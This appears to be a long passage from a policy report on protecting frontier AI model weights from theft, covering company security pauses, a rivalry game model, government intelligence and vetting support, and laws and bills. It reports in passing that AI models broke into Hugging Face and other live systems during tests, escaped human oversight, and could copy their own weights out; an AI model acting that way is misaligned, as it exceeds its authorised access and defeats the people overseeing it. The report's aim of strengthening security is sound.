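Executives can stop valuable work when they want to, as OpenAI did after its models broke into Hugging Face. It immediately stopped running frontier models on its research clusters for any job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed each type of job to decide whether it was safe. OpenAI says that raising security in its research environments has caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

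On 7 August, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access, and better protection and encryption for weights. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* reported that a "significant number" of workloads did not yet meet the new standard.

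Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes the Astra pause to OpenAI's own evaluations of the model, which came less than a month after the Hugging Face incident. No known theft of weights prompted the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards during the development of such a model, so executives were partly following a rule they had set themselves.

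Fortune (2026) reported that the pause delayed the release by some weeks. At the $500 million a month assumed earlier for a new release, a three-week delay would have cost or postponed about $350 million in sales, more than three times the $100 million assumed for reaching SL3.

OpenAI also withdrew the internal model that had posted its test results online. No law required this, as Transformer points out. One employee said the withdrawal came at the expense of "internal acceleration", meaning the speed of the company's own research. OpenAI later improved the safeguards and restored the model for internal use.

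Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. At $500,000 a year each, three months of their time would cost about $19 million, though delays to their products could easily cost more. eSecurity Planet describes the move as part of an earlier companywide security push, so the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July may not have caused it.

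Those incidents did lead to other changes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment. According to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The competitor's disclosure seems to have led to better security at Anthropic.

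Anthropic has since reduced standing access to systems that contain weights, which is permission that staff hold all the time rather than request for a task. It also blocks outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Both measures make theft harder, whether by an employee, a hacker or the model itself. Neither requires a new kind of chip or a shielded building, so Anthropic could probably have started on them earlier.

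These decisions are good evidence that leaders can override objections about speed, but weaker evidence that they will do so to prevent theft. When a model breaks into another company, the victim can complain, and the break-in may also delay a release. An intelligence service may copy weights without leaving any sign, so executives who respond quickly to visible failures could still neglect the danger of theft.

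### The rivalry argument

Executives often have a competitor in mind when they refuse to slow down. They argue that a careful company will fall behind a careless one, whose weights will then be the ones worth stealing.

A game with two developers shows when this argument works. Each developer decides whether to adopt a security measure. Let *b* be what a developer gains by protecting its own weights, *c* the cost of the measure, including slower work, and *m* the business a developer loses to its rival if it slows down alone. The table gives one developer's payoff relative to neither adopting the measure.

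| | Rival adopts it | Rival doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Developer adopts it | b − c | b − c − m |
| Developer doesn't | m | 0 |

If b − c is greater than m, a developer does better by adopting the measure, whatever its rival does. If b is less than c, the measure isn't worth it to either developer, even if both adopt it. Rivalry is the obstacle only when b − c is positive but smaller than m. In that case, which economists call a prisoner's dilemma, both developers would be better off if both adopted the measure, but each does better by leaving it to the other.

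With invented figures in billions of dollars, the results might look like this:

| | b | c | m | Both adopt | Adopts alone | Only the rival adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measures for SL3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Measures for SL5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

At SL3, a developer should adopt the security measures without waiting for its rival. At SL5, a developer that adopts them alone loses $1 billion, while its rival gains $2 billion. Neither therefore adopts them, and each misses out on the $1 billion it would have gained if both had. A rule binding both developers would solve this, as would a subsidy of more than $1 billion for each developer that adopts the measures.

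The game leaves out the possibility that a thief needs only one frontier model. If a rival's equally good model is easy to steal, a developer that protects its own weights preserves less of its lead. Suppose *b* is $3 billion when the rival also protects its weights but only $1 billion when it doesn't, with *c* at $1.5 billion and *m* at $0.5 billion. A developer that adopts the measure alone loses $1 billion. If both adopt it, each gains $1.5 billion, more than the $0.5 billion it would gain by not adopting it while the other does. Each is then willing to protect its weights as long as it can trust the other to do the same. Reliable outside inspection might be enough to get both to adopt the measure, without a subsidy or a penalty.

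Some company policies reflect this problem. Anthropic won't commit to SL4 unilaterally, and Google DeepMind treats that level as a task for the whole field. Anthropic's plan to keep ASL-3 protection for less dangerous models doesn't depend on what other companies do.

A conditional promise can help if companies can check one another's security. If one developer promised to adopt SL4 as soon as two named rivals did, each rival would know that going ahead wouldn't leave it at a disadvantage for long. Without published security levels, a company that wants to wait can always say that its rivals aren't ready, whether its executives fear losing ground or just dislike restrictions. GovAI's worry that others will use Anthropic's change as an excuse applies here too.

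### When protecting one's own weights pays anyway

One obvious objection to the rivalry argument is that weights are a company's own property, and companies don't usually wait for competitors before protecting something valuable. Security can also preserve a lead. Suppose a developer is six months ahead and a theft would wipe out that lead. A measure that cuts the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 5 percent would then save an average of 0.9 months of lead a year. It would be worth adopting if it delayed research by two weeks a year, but not if it delayed research by two months.

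The reply is strongest at SL1 and SL2, which consist mostly of ordinary good practice. It probably also holds at SL3 for a large developer, because the estimated cost is small compared with what the company could lose. A developer with no lead has less to protect, and if its model is no better than one anyone can download, even SL3 may not be worth the cost.

The commercial argument for security often fails at SL4 and SL5, because the restrictions slow down a large part of the company and the thieves they are meant to stop may never compete with it for customers. The most likely exception is a developer that keeps its best model for its own research.

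If the reply holds at SL3, rivalry can't explain why a leading developer hasn't reached that level. The developer may have found the measures far more disruptive than RAND expects, or its executives may think theft is less likely or less harmful than it is in the invented figures. The executives may also have given in to researchers who wanted to keep their access.

Anthropic's recent cuts to standing access could test this. If a later risk report no longer excludes insiders who can reach the weights, and Anthropic got there without a new law, a special building or a large expense, then it had probably been missing a decision by its leaders.

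## Government procedure: clearances, intelligence and expert help

A developer can hire guards, testers and engineers, but it can't buy secret intelligence about a foreign spy agency's plans. Governments also have red teams (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission) that know how other states break in, databases for background checks, and protective technology that agencies have been reluctant to share. Government procedure limits security if developers are ready to use this help but can't get it.

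### RAND's 17 interviews

For *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (RAND, 2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues interviewed 17 people from the federal government, the AI industry and the cybersecurity community between January and March 2025. They asked those in industry which measures from SL2 to SL5 were hardest to put in place, whether they lacked time, budget or staff, and how the government could help.

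The study presents the answers as areas for cooperation and does not rank measures by difficulty. It proposes common technical standards, better intelligence sharing, government red teams and help with vetting staff. In a separate exercise, the team compared RAND's 126 measures for SL2 to SL4 with five existing sets of security guidance, which is the closest it came to listing difficult measures. The measures without a detailed standard included output limits, monitoring of how people and software interact with the weights, simulated thefts and checks on investors.

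A security measure is harder to specify and inspect without a standard, but a company can still adopt it. For example, developers can work from the controls in RAND's SL3 framework without waiting for a government standard for AI.

The sample of 17 was small and lopsided. Few interviewees worked for an AI developer at the time, and some federal experts were reluctant to talk while a new administration was taking over. The interviewers also suggested examples of possible help, such as money, intelligence and technical assistance, and most people will say that free help would be useful. The interviews are therefore better evidence of where a government could contribute than of what holds companies back.

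### Warnings about attackers

Mitch and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threat information. Tactical information, such as the internet address an attacker is using, helps a security team block an intrusion. Operational information describes a campaign and its methods. Strategic information helps executives understand which states want their models and how badly. One industry expert told RAND that the government shares too much tactical information, which companies can often find on their own, and too little information that could guide executives.

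Strategic warnings could change how much a company is willing to spend on security. Suppose a theft would cost a developer $20 billion and half of all state attempts would succeed. If its executives put the chance of an attempt at 5 percent a year, the expected annual loss is $500 million. If an intelligence agency persuades them that the chance is 50 percent, the expected annual loss rises to $5 billion.

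To receive a classified warning, a company normally has to go through these steps:

1. A federal agency that needs to share secrets with the company sponsors it, usually through a contract.
2. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) reviews the company and its security procedures.
3. Selected employees, who must be US citizens, apply for clearances, and DCSA investigates them.
4. The company builds or borrows a secure room where they can read the material.
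5. Cleared employees discuss it only with colleagues who have the clearance and a need to know.

A developer without classified contracts can get stuck at the first step. The last step is a problem even for a company that has completed the others, because the person who learns about an attack may not be allowed to explain it to the engineer who could stop it.

Agencies can avoid most of this with a tearline, a version of the warning without the details that would reveal its source. In an example from Mitch and colleagues, intelligence officers write a tearline about a phishing campaign, and a lead agency passes it to the developers. Each developer searches its systems and reports back, even if it finds nothing. The lead agency combines the reports, removes the companies' names and returns the results to the intelligence officers. The officers then send further details to any developer that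 found signs of the attack.

This requires a lead agency, and people in industry complained of too many contact points. Several programmes already offer parts of the service:

| Programme | Run by | What it offers | Limitation for a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center | National Security Agency (NSA) | Threat intelligence, testing and guidance | Mainly for defence contractors |
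| Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Exercises and exchange of unclassified reports | Participation is voluntary |
| Defence contractors' sharing programme | Department of Defense | Classified and unclassified warnings, free analysis of malicious software | For defence contractors |
| InfraGard | FBI | Warnings about threats to critical infrastructure | Not specific to AI |
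| IT-ISAC | Information technology companies | Exchange of threats and best practice | No group for frontier developers when RAND wrote |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers | Exchange of vulnerabilities and threats | Depends on what members choose to share |

Another forum for sharing threat information might not help much. In a 2019 survey cited by Mitch and colleagues, fewer than a fifth of IT practitioners named a government sharing programme as their main source of threat information. Mitch and colleagues therefore want AI developers to say what they need before anyone builds a new platform. They also suggest that US intelligence agencies give threats to AI developers a higher priority, because agencies can't warn companies about threats they haven't looked for.

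Agencies have since shown that they can issue useful warnings that don't require readers to hold clearances, by publishing an advisory on distillation in September 2026. In it, the agencies asked American developers to share what they knew across companies and cloud platforms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. A warning about weight theft might reveal more about its source, because the agency may have learned of the plot from a spy or an intercepted message.

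A June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to set up a clearinghouse with industry for finding and patching software flaws. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compares it to the AI information-sharing centre proposed in the administration's AI Action Plan. Faster patching would help protect weights, but it doesn't replace warning a developer that a particular state is recruiting its staff.

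### Testers who attack like a state

A commercial red team can try stolen passwords, known flaws and deception. Some government teams can also use classified intelligence to imitate how Russian or Chinese operators behave. They also have more time. A CISA team spent eight months on one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two to three months.

The NSA already tests the security of defence contractors, and CISA offers free tests to operators of critical infrastructure. Mitch and colleagues propose extending free tests to frontier developers. The testers and the developer would first agree on what the testers may attack, how to avoid disrupting work and who may see the findings. If the weights are in a rented data centre, the cloud provider would presumably have to agree too.

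Government red teams may be unable to meet requests because they are short of staff and in high demand, and cuts in early 2025 reduced CISA's red teams. Developers may not want officials inside their networks who could see trade secrets or find failings that lead to tighter regulation. RAND suggests starting with a gentler "purple team" exercise, in which the developer's defenders watch the attack and work with the testers as it happens.

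Nevo wants much tougher testing, with quarterly exercises led by the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA that use physical break-ins, insider credentials and unpublished vulnerabilities. Testing six developers this way would take 24 exercises a year. If each exercise occupied a team for two months, the work would take four teams full-time. That is a modest number for a government, but the armed forces also want these specialists.

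A company below SL3 doesn't need government testers yet. Ordinary testers can find excessive access rights and forgotten copies of the weights, so spending eight months of a government team's time on these would be wasteful. Government testers become valuable when a developer claims it can resist attacks by states, because a commercial team can't show that the claim is true.

### Vetting a workforce that includes foreign nationals

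An AI company can check a person's jobs, debts and criminal record, but it can't search intelligence files for links to a foreign spy agency. Mitch and colleagues describe three ways the government could help.

| Type of check | Advantage | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Full clearance for staff in sensitive jobs, even without a federal contract | DCSA investigates and then keeps monitoring criminal, financial and terrorism records | US citizens only; adds to DCSA's workload |
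| Background investigation without a clearance | Could cover foreign nationals; the company decides what to do with the result | DCSA would need new legal authority and procedures |
| Search of security databases, with a pass or fail result | Simple for the company | May miss negligence, financial motives and people with no record |

Two programmes in other industries resemble the third option. The Transportation Security Administration checks the identity, criminal history and possible terrorist links of people who work in ports. Chemical plants submitted names for checking against a terrorist watchlist until the programme's legal authority lapsed in 2023. These checks identified at least ten people with suspected terrorist links who had sought access.

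A terrorist watchlist won't identify an engineer who is secretly negotiating a job with a foreign competitor. Checks can also flag innocent people. Suppose a developer submits the names of 1,000 employees, two of whom are spies, and the check catches one of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 11 people, and if the company were told only that each had failed, it couldn't tell which one was the spy.

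Many AI researchers were born abroad, and those who haven't become US citizens can't apply for clearances. If 20 of the 50 people who need direct access to weights aren't citizens, a clearance requirement would leave those 20 unvetted or force the company to replace them.

The law also limits how employers can screen applicants on their own. California bars employers from asking about criminal history on an initial job application, though they may ask after making a conditional offer. Under the federal Immigration and Nationality Act, an employer generally can't prefer citizens to permanent residents when hiring unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A developer that chose to hire only citizens for jobs with access to weights would therefore take a legal risk that a contractor following a government rule would not. Nevo suggests exemptions from employment law for sensitive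 AI jobs, citing nuclear regulation as a precedent.

A recent case has drawn attention to insiders. In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, and accused him of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The White House official who cited the case as a warning did not say that a state was behind it. The charge is unproven and concerns conversations, not weights. The case does not show whether foreign employees are more likely to steal than citizens, or whether a background check would have raised any concern.

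A company can reduce the number of people who need thorough vetting by restricting access to the weights. In the earlier example of a developer with 1,000 employees, only the 50 who could still copy the weights would need the most thorough checks. Most foreign researchers could then keep working on the models without a clearance. Keeping that group small is harder at SL5, because people who enter a protected zone unescorted can tamper with hardware even if they have no login.

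### Technology that agencies keep to themselves

Governments have long protected equipment that an enemy might capture or eavesdrop on. Some of their methods make a chip erase its secrets when someone opens it, and others stop a machine from leaking signals. Nevo notes that the US government has withheld some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. Explaining how a protection works also makes it easier to defeat.

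Developers have no single office to apply to. An agency that owns such a technology could license or release it, and Nevo also suggests using federal research grants for small companies to build it into commercial products. He proposes that CISA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, run facilities where testers try to break AI hardware. He also wants the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund most of the development of new protections from the laboratory to a product.

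Timing matters more here than with the other kinds of help. Suppose a chip maker will finish one design in 12 months and the next two years later. If an agency releases the technology after nine months, there may just be time to include it in the first design. If the agency takes 15 months, the developer has to wait for the next design, so the extra six months delay the technology's use in the data centre by two years.

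### Whether the agencies have the capacity

The four bodies most likely to do this work already have other duties.

| Body | Relevant work | Resources |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models and develops AI standards | $10 million in fiscal 2026; $28 million requested for 2027 |
| CISA | Issues warnings and tests networks | Nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025; proposed cut of $707 million for 2027 |
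| NSA's AI Security Center | Advises and tests defence contractors | The NSA's budget is classified |
| DCSA | Investigates people for clearances | Backlog down 24 percent by May 2025, but still substantial |

CAISI's $10 million is the same as in the previous two years, according to FedScoop. NIST gives its current funding as $11.0 million, and the Institute for Progress puts the operating budget at $15 million, so the three figures may cover different things. A bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Obernolte, thinks the centre will need closer to $100 million.

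At $500,000 a year for each specialist, the figure used earlier for developers, $10 million pays for 20 people and $28 million for 56. Government salaries are lower, so CAISI could perhaps hire more, but even the larger team would have to split its time between weight security and CAISI's other work.

The CISA figures come from MeriTalk, and Congress would have to approve the proposed cut. The agency also couldn't plan confidently for 2026. The White House's *Budget of the United States Government, Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) notes that Congress had still not enacted the 2026 funding bill for CISA's parent department when officials prepared the document. RAND's proposals for free tests, staff screening and faster warnings would all add to CISA's work while its staff shrinks.

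### Agreements about models, not about weights

Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes CAISI's published agreements with developers as voluntary arrangements to evaluate models before release for risks involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. Participants include Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to a software security executive quoted by CPO Magazine. These evaluations can show why a model's weights need protection, for example by finding that it can help build a weapon, but they don't test whether anyone can steal the weights.

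Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration was working with companies on secret safety measures. These could include protection for weights, but outsiders cannot judge them.

The June order also invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before they release a model, as Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) explains. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the handling of model weights and trade secrets among the details still to be settled. Agencies don't need a copy of the weights if they test the model through the developer's interface, and holding one would create another site to protect. In the earlier example of ten sites, each with an independent 2 percent yearly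 risk of theft, an eleventh site would raise the overall yearly risk from 18.3 to 19.9 percent.

The NSA has a large part in this testing. Its deputy director wants access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The agency also runs a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. Developers can't opt out of this assessment and may not learn the results (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA could therefore conclude that a model would be especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and the company guarding the model might not know.

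Politics can also interrupt cooperation. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that in March the defence secretary moved to remove Anthropic from military work after a dispute over safety limits in its contracts, though the NSA kept working with the company. By June, White House limits had cut off parts of the NSA from Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Clearances and NSA testing usually depend on government contracts, so a dispute over a model's military use could also leave its weights less well protected, although neither report shows that Anthropic lost help with security.

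### Which levels need the government

The measures divide roughly like this:

| Level | What the developer can do itself | What the government can add |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | All of it | Public warnings |
| SL3 | Restrict access, run private background checks, hire testers | Common standards and better warnings |
| SL4 | Install hardware output limits and isolate sensitive systems | Strategic intelligence, testers who use state methods, checks for foreign intelligence links |
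| SL5 | Order the building, commercial encryptors and some secure hardware | Withheld technology, the best red teams, stronger vetting and higher-grade encryptors |

Government procedure doesn't limit security up to SL3, since a developer can reach that level without asking any agency for help or permission. Google and Microsoft already take part in classified intelligence sharing, but they don't promise noticeably more security than newer companies such as Anthropic, as they should if lack of access to classified intelligence were the main obstacle. This comparison covers only promises, but it gives little support to the idea that clearances are what the other companies lack.

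The developers' requests suggest the opposite. Anthropic has asked for quicker clearances and regular collaboration with intelligence agencies, and it presumably expects to benefit. But writing to the government takes a company almost no effort. Stronger evidence would be a developer that had finished its own SL3 work, asked for a particular test or briefing, and been unable to get it.

Slow government procedure weakens a company's security at SL4 but doesn't necessarily prevent it from reaching that level. A developer can install a hardware output limit without a briefing, but it may choose the wrong limit if it doesn't know how patient its attackers are. It also has to rely on commercial testers for evidence that its defences work against state-backed groups.

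At SL5, government delays matter less than a refusal to help. If a shielded building takes three years to build, an eight-month wait for a security clearance adds no delay as long as the employee applies early. But an agency can hold up the whole project if it never releases its anti-tamper technology or never agrees to test the finished facility. A developer might find a commercial substitute for the technology, but it would still need people with state-level skills to try to break in.

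## Political will: what governments have required and what they have left voluntary

Governments can require developers to protect their model weights, check whether they comply, and punish them if they don't. Several laws now address weight security, but those with the widest reach let developers decide how much protection is enough.

### What the laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the models and the physical infrastructure they run on, but it doesn't define "adequate". The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations.

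The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, is more specific. Developers that sign it have to identify the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They also have to keep a register of every device and location that holds unreleased weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, check the backgrounds of staff who could access them, and have external reviewers assess their security. They can substitute other measures that achieve the same aims. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 as the minimum, but the final version, published that July, doesn't specify a level.

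This leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Anthropic signed the Code, but its February 2026 risk report excluded the insiders best placed to take its weights. Whether that satisfies the Act depends on what the European Commission accepts as adequate.

The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, and it requested information about their security practices the same month. It can follow up by evaluating a model itself and ordering the developer to reduce the risk, and it can fine a company for false answers. Requesting information is the mildest of these steps, so it shows that the Commission is interested in security but not yet that it is willing to enforce a particular standard.

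California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders.

| Law | What it requires for weights | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
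| California's SB 53 | A published account of how the developer protects unreleased weights, which it must follow | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published framework similar to California's | State attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. Its law, SB 315, requires safety audits, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Crowell & Moring. An audit can reveal whether a developer follows its framework, but it won't strengthen a framework that requires little.

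Congress has so far approached AI security through government purchasing. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against theft, and to put them into its contracts. The components to be protected include model weights. The provision places no duty on developers that don't supply the Pentagon.

### Fines and promises

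For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, the largest European fine would be $300 million, while California could fine it $1 million per violation. Reaching SL3 would cost $100 million, as assumed earlier. The developer would save nothing by skipping the work if it expected a one-in-three chance of the full European fine for staying below SL3. In California, it would have to expect fines for 100 violations to cancel out the savings.

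California's law also gives developers a reason to promise less security. A company that publishes a commitment to SL4 and reaches only SL3 breaks the law, while one that commits to SL2 and reaches it does not. When Anthropic separated its own plans from its industry recommendations in 2026, it probably also reduced the commitments California could enforce against it.

Another gap in SB 53 is that developers have to report a theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model for its own research, the developer wouldn't have to tell California. By contrast, signatories of the European Code have to report a serious breach involving stolen weights within about five days of learning of it.

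### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. The companies will monitor their models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, an outside auditor will assess them independently, and a board committee will receive the results.

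None of the four commitments mentions weights or theft. The accord mentions cybersecurity only as an area in which companies should monitor their models' capabilities. The voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from leading developers in July 2023 included investing in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights. The government therefore asked companies for less on weight security in 2026 than in 2023, although their models had become far more capable.

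The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding. The accord says only that turning the commitments into law "may make sense" as the technology develops. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

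The accord could still help indirectly if outside auditors gave rival developers enough trust in each other to adopt costly safeguards together. But it doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Two companies could therefore pass very different audits and learn little about each other's defences.

The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, which they could extend to cover model weights. Crowell & Moring warn that this may raise antitrust concerns, and private plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Legal advice may therefore make a company hesitate to agree on an expensive security measure with its rivals. A law requiring the measure would largely remove that worry.

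### What Congress is considering

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill, the Great American AI Act. It would require developers to publish frameworks that cover their security procedures and to have independent organisations audit them, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The sponsors then split the 269-page draft into 11 bills, because a single bill would have gone through as many as eight committees.

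The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department would license the organisations that assess developers. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and the government could impose civil or criminal penalties on a company that didn't comply.

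The FRONTIER Act would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the wider package would override state rules on how companies build models, and that this provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The effect on weight security would depend on the federal rules. An enforced national standard would improve on California's $1 million fine, but a vague duty to describe security procedures could require no more of developers than current law does.

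A different bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, deals directly with stolen weights. Introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, it would have developers report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering it. According to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, reportable incidents include unauthorised access to weights and theft of weights, even if no one is hurt. The reports would give the government a better idea of how often weights are stolen, but they would cover only the thefts that developers notice.

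Senate negotiators have worked on a draft bill that would give developers a duty of care and let Washington block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). If the duty of care covered careless storage of weights, it could reduce the externality described earlier. Suppose courts made the invented developer pay a quarter of the $180 billion that a theft costs other people. Its potential loss would rise from $20 billion to $65 billion, and Gordon and Loeb's cap on its extra security spending would rise from $1.5 billion to $4.8 billion. However, a developer that went bankrupt would pay less, and victims might struggle to prove that the stolen model had harmed them.

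Members of Congress have proposed many AI bills, but the bills move slowly. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* reports that three Democratic senators, led by Mark Warner, introduced another in October, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. In July, the House Science Committee passed the bills assigned to it, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte, who called the process "frustratingly slow", hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed.

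### What politicians are worried about

On 30 September 2026, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (as xAI is now also known). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access the companies' model weights illegally, and for details of their defences. Alper also reports, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* (Reuters), that Khanna thought a theft by China could wipe out America's lead in AI. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

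The questions in the letters are the right ones, but the lawmaker who wrote them is in the minority party and can't issue a subpoena on his own, so a company can decline to answer or describe its policies without saying how well they work. Full answers would be valuable because a developer may know about failed attempts that it has never made public.

Other politicians are more concerned about developers copying a model by training on its answers. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would direct the government to identify Chinese and Russian entities that distil American models in this way and to consider sanctions against them, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. A November report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) focuses on the spread of Chinese open-weight models and the abilities their makers extracted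 from American ones. Sanctions are politically easier than a security mandate because the cost falls mainly on foreign companies.

Campaigners have mostly asked for protection against the models themselves. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a broad coalition of groups urged the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards. Their letter cites incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight and hacked other systems. A law written in response could include weight security, since a model copying itself out of a data centre would have to copy its weights. But legislators thinking only of escaping models might not address theft by bribed employees or foreign spies.

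### The June 2026 directive

The executive branch can act much faster than Congress. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Anthropic had published its safety assessment of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. If the letter came after the assessment, the department sent it within three weeks of publication.

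That account comes from a small news site, so its details may be unreliable. The site calls the letter the first US export control applied directly to model weights. But the Biden administration had issued a general rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, days before companies had to comply. The letter may still have been the first such control on a particular company's models.

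Commerce could move quickly because export law already lets it tell a single company that it needs a licence, without a general regulation, public comment or a vote. The letter shows that officials will restrict a leading American developer's business when they see a danger in foreign access. It isn't evidence that Washington could impose SL3 in three weeks, because a security mandate for all developers would require more than a letter.

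The directive also did little against theft, because someone stealing the weights would ignore a licensing requirement. If it covered foreign employees in the United States, as export rules on technology often do, it might have helped indirectly by requiring Anthropic to limit who could reach the weights. Commerce can attach conditions to a licence, so it could in principle require particular safeguards at any foreign site that holds a copy. The government would need a different legal tool to require them at a site inside the United States.

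On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order that invites developers to give the government early access to their models. Mills notes that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. In the same month, therefore, the administration was willing to require a licence for foreign access but not for releasing a model at home. It seems more willing to compel developers when the aim is to keep foreigners out.

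### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues set out four ways to get developers to adopt better security. They rated each on how much security it would achieve, how likely developers would be to comply, and how much it would burden industry. The ratings in the table are theirs. The last column is based on the authority each option needs.

| Option | Security | Compliance | Burden | Whose support it needs |
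|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory government standards | High | High | High | Congress and, normally, the president |
| Authorisation for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium | The White House and the officials who write purchasing rules |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low | The leading developers |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low | Agencies willing to help |

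These are judgements rather than measurements, and RAND itself considers some of them uncertain. For example, in a more detailed comparison in the same study, RAND rates the burden of industry certification as moderate.

Under the mandatory option, Congress would give a renamed and enlarged CAISI the power to set and enforce standards. A developer's duties would depend on how much computing it used to train a model. A developer that used more than 10²⁶ operations would have to write a security plan that covers attacks by states, undergo regular audits and let government testers try to break in. It would also have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and less serious ones every quarter. Its employees could report violations confidentially, with legal protection against retaliation.

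A developer that failed an audit would first get a deadline, such as 30 days for a critical flaw. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day. RAND suggests capping the total at a percentage of revenue, such as 2 percent. At that rate, a developer with $10 billion in revenue would reach its $200 million cap after 38 days. The regulator could also stop the developer from training or releasing models until it fixed the problem, which would probably be a worse threat than the fine to a company racing its competitors.

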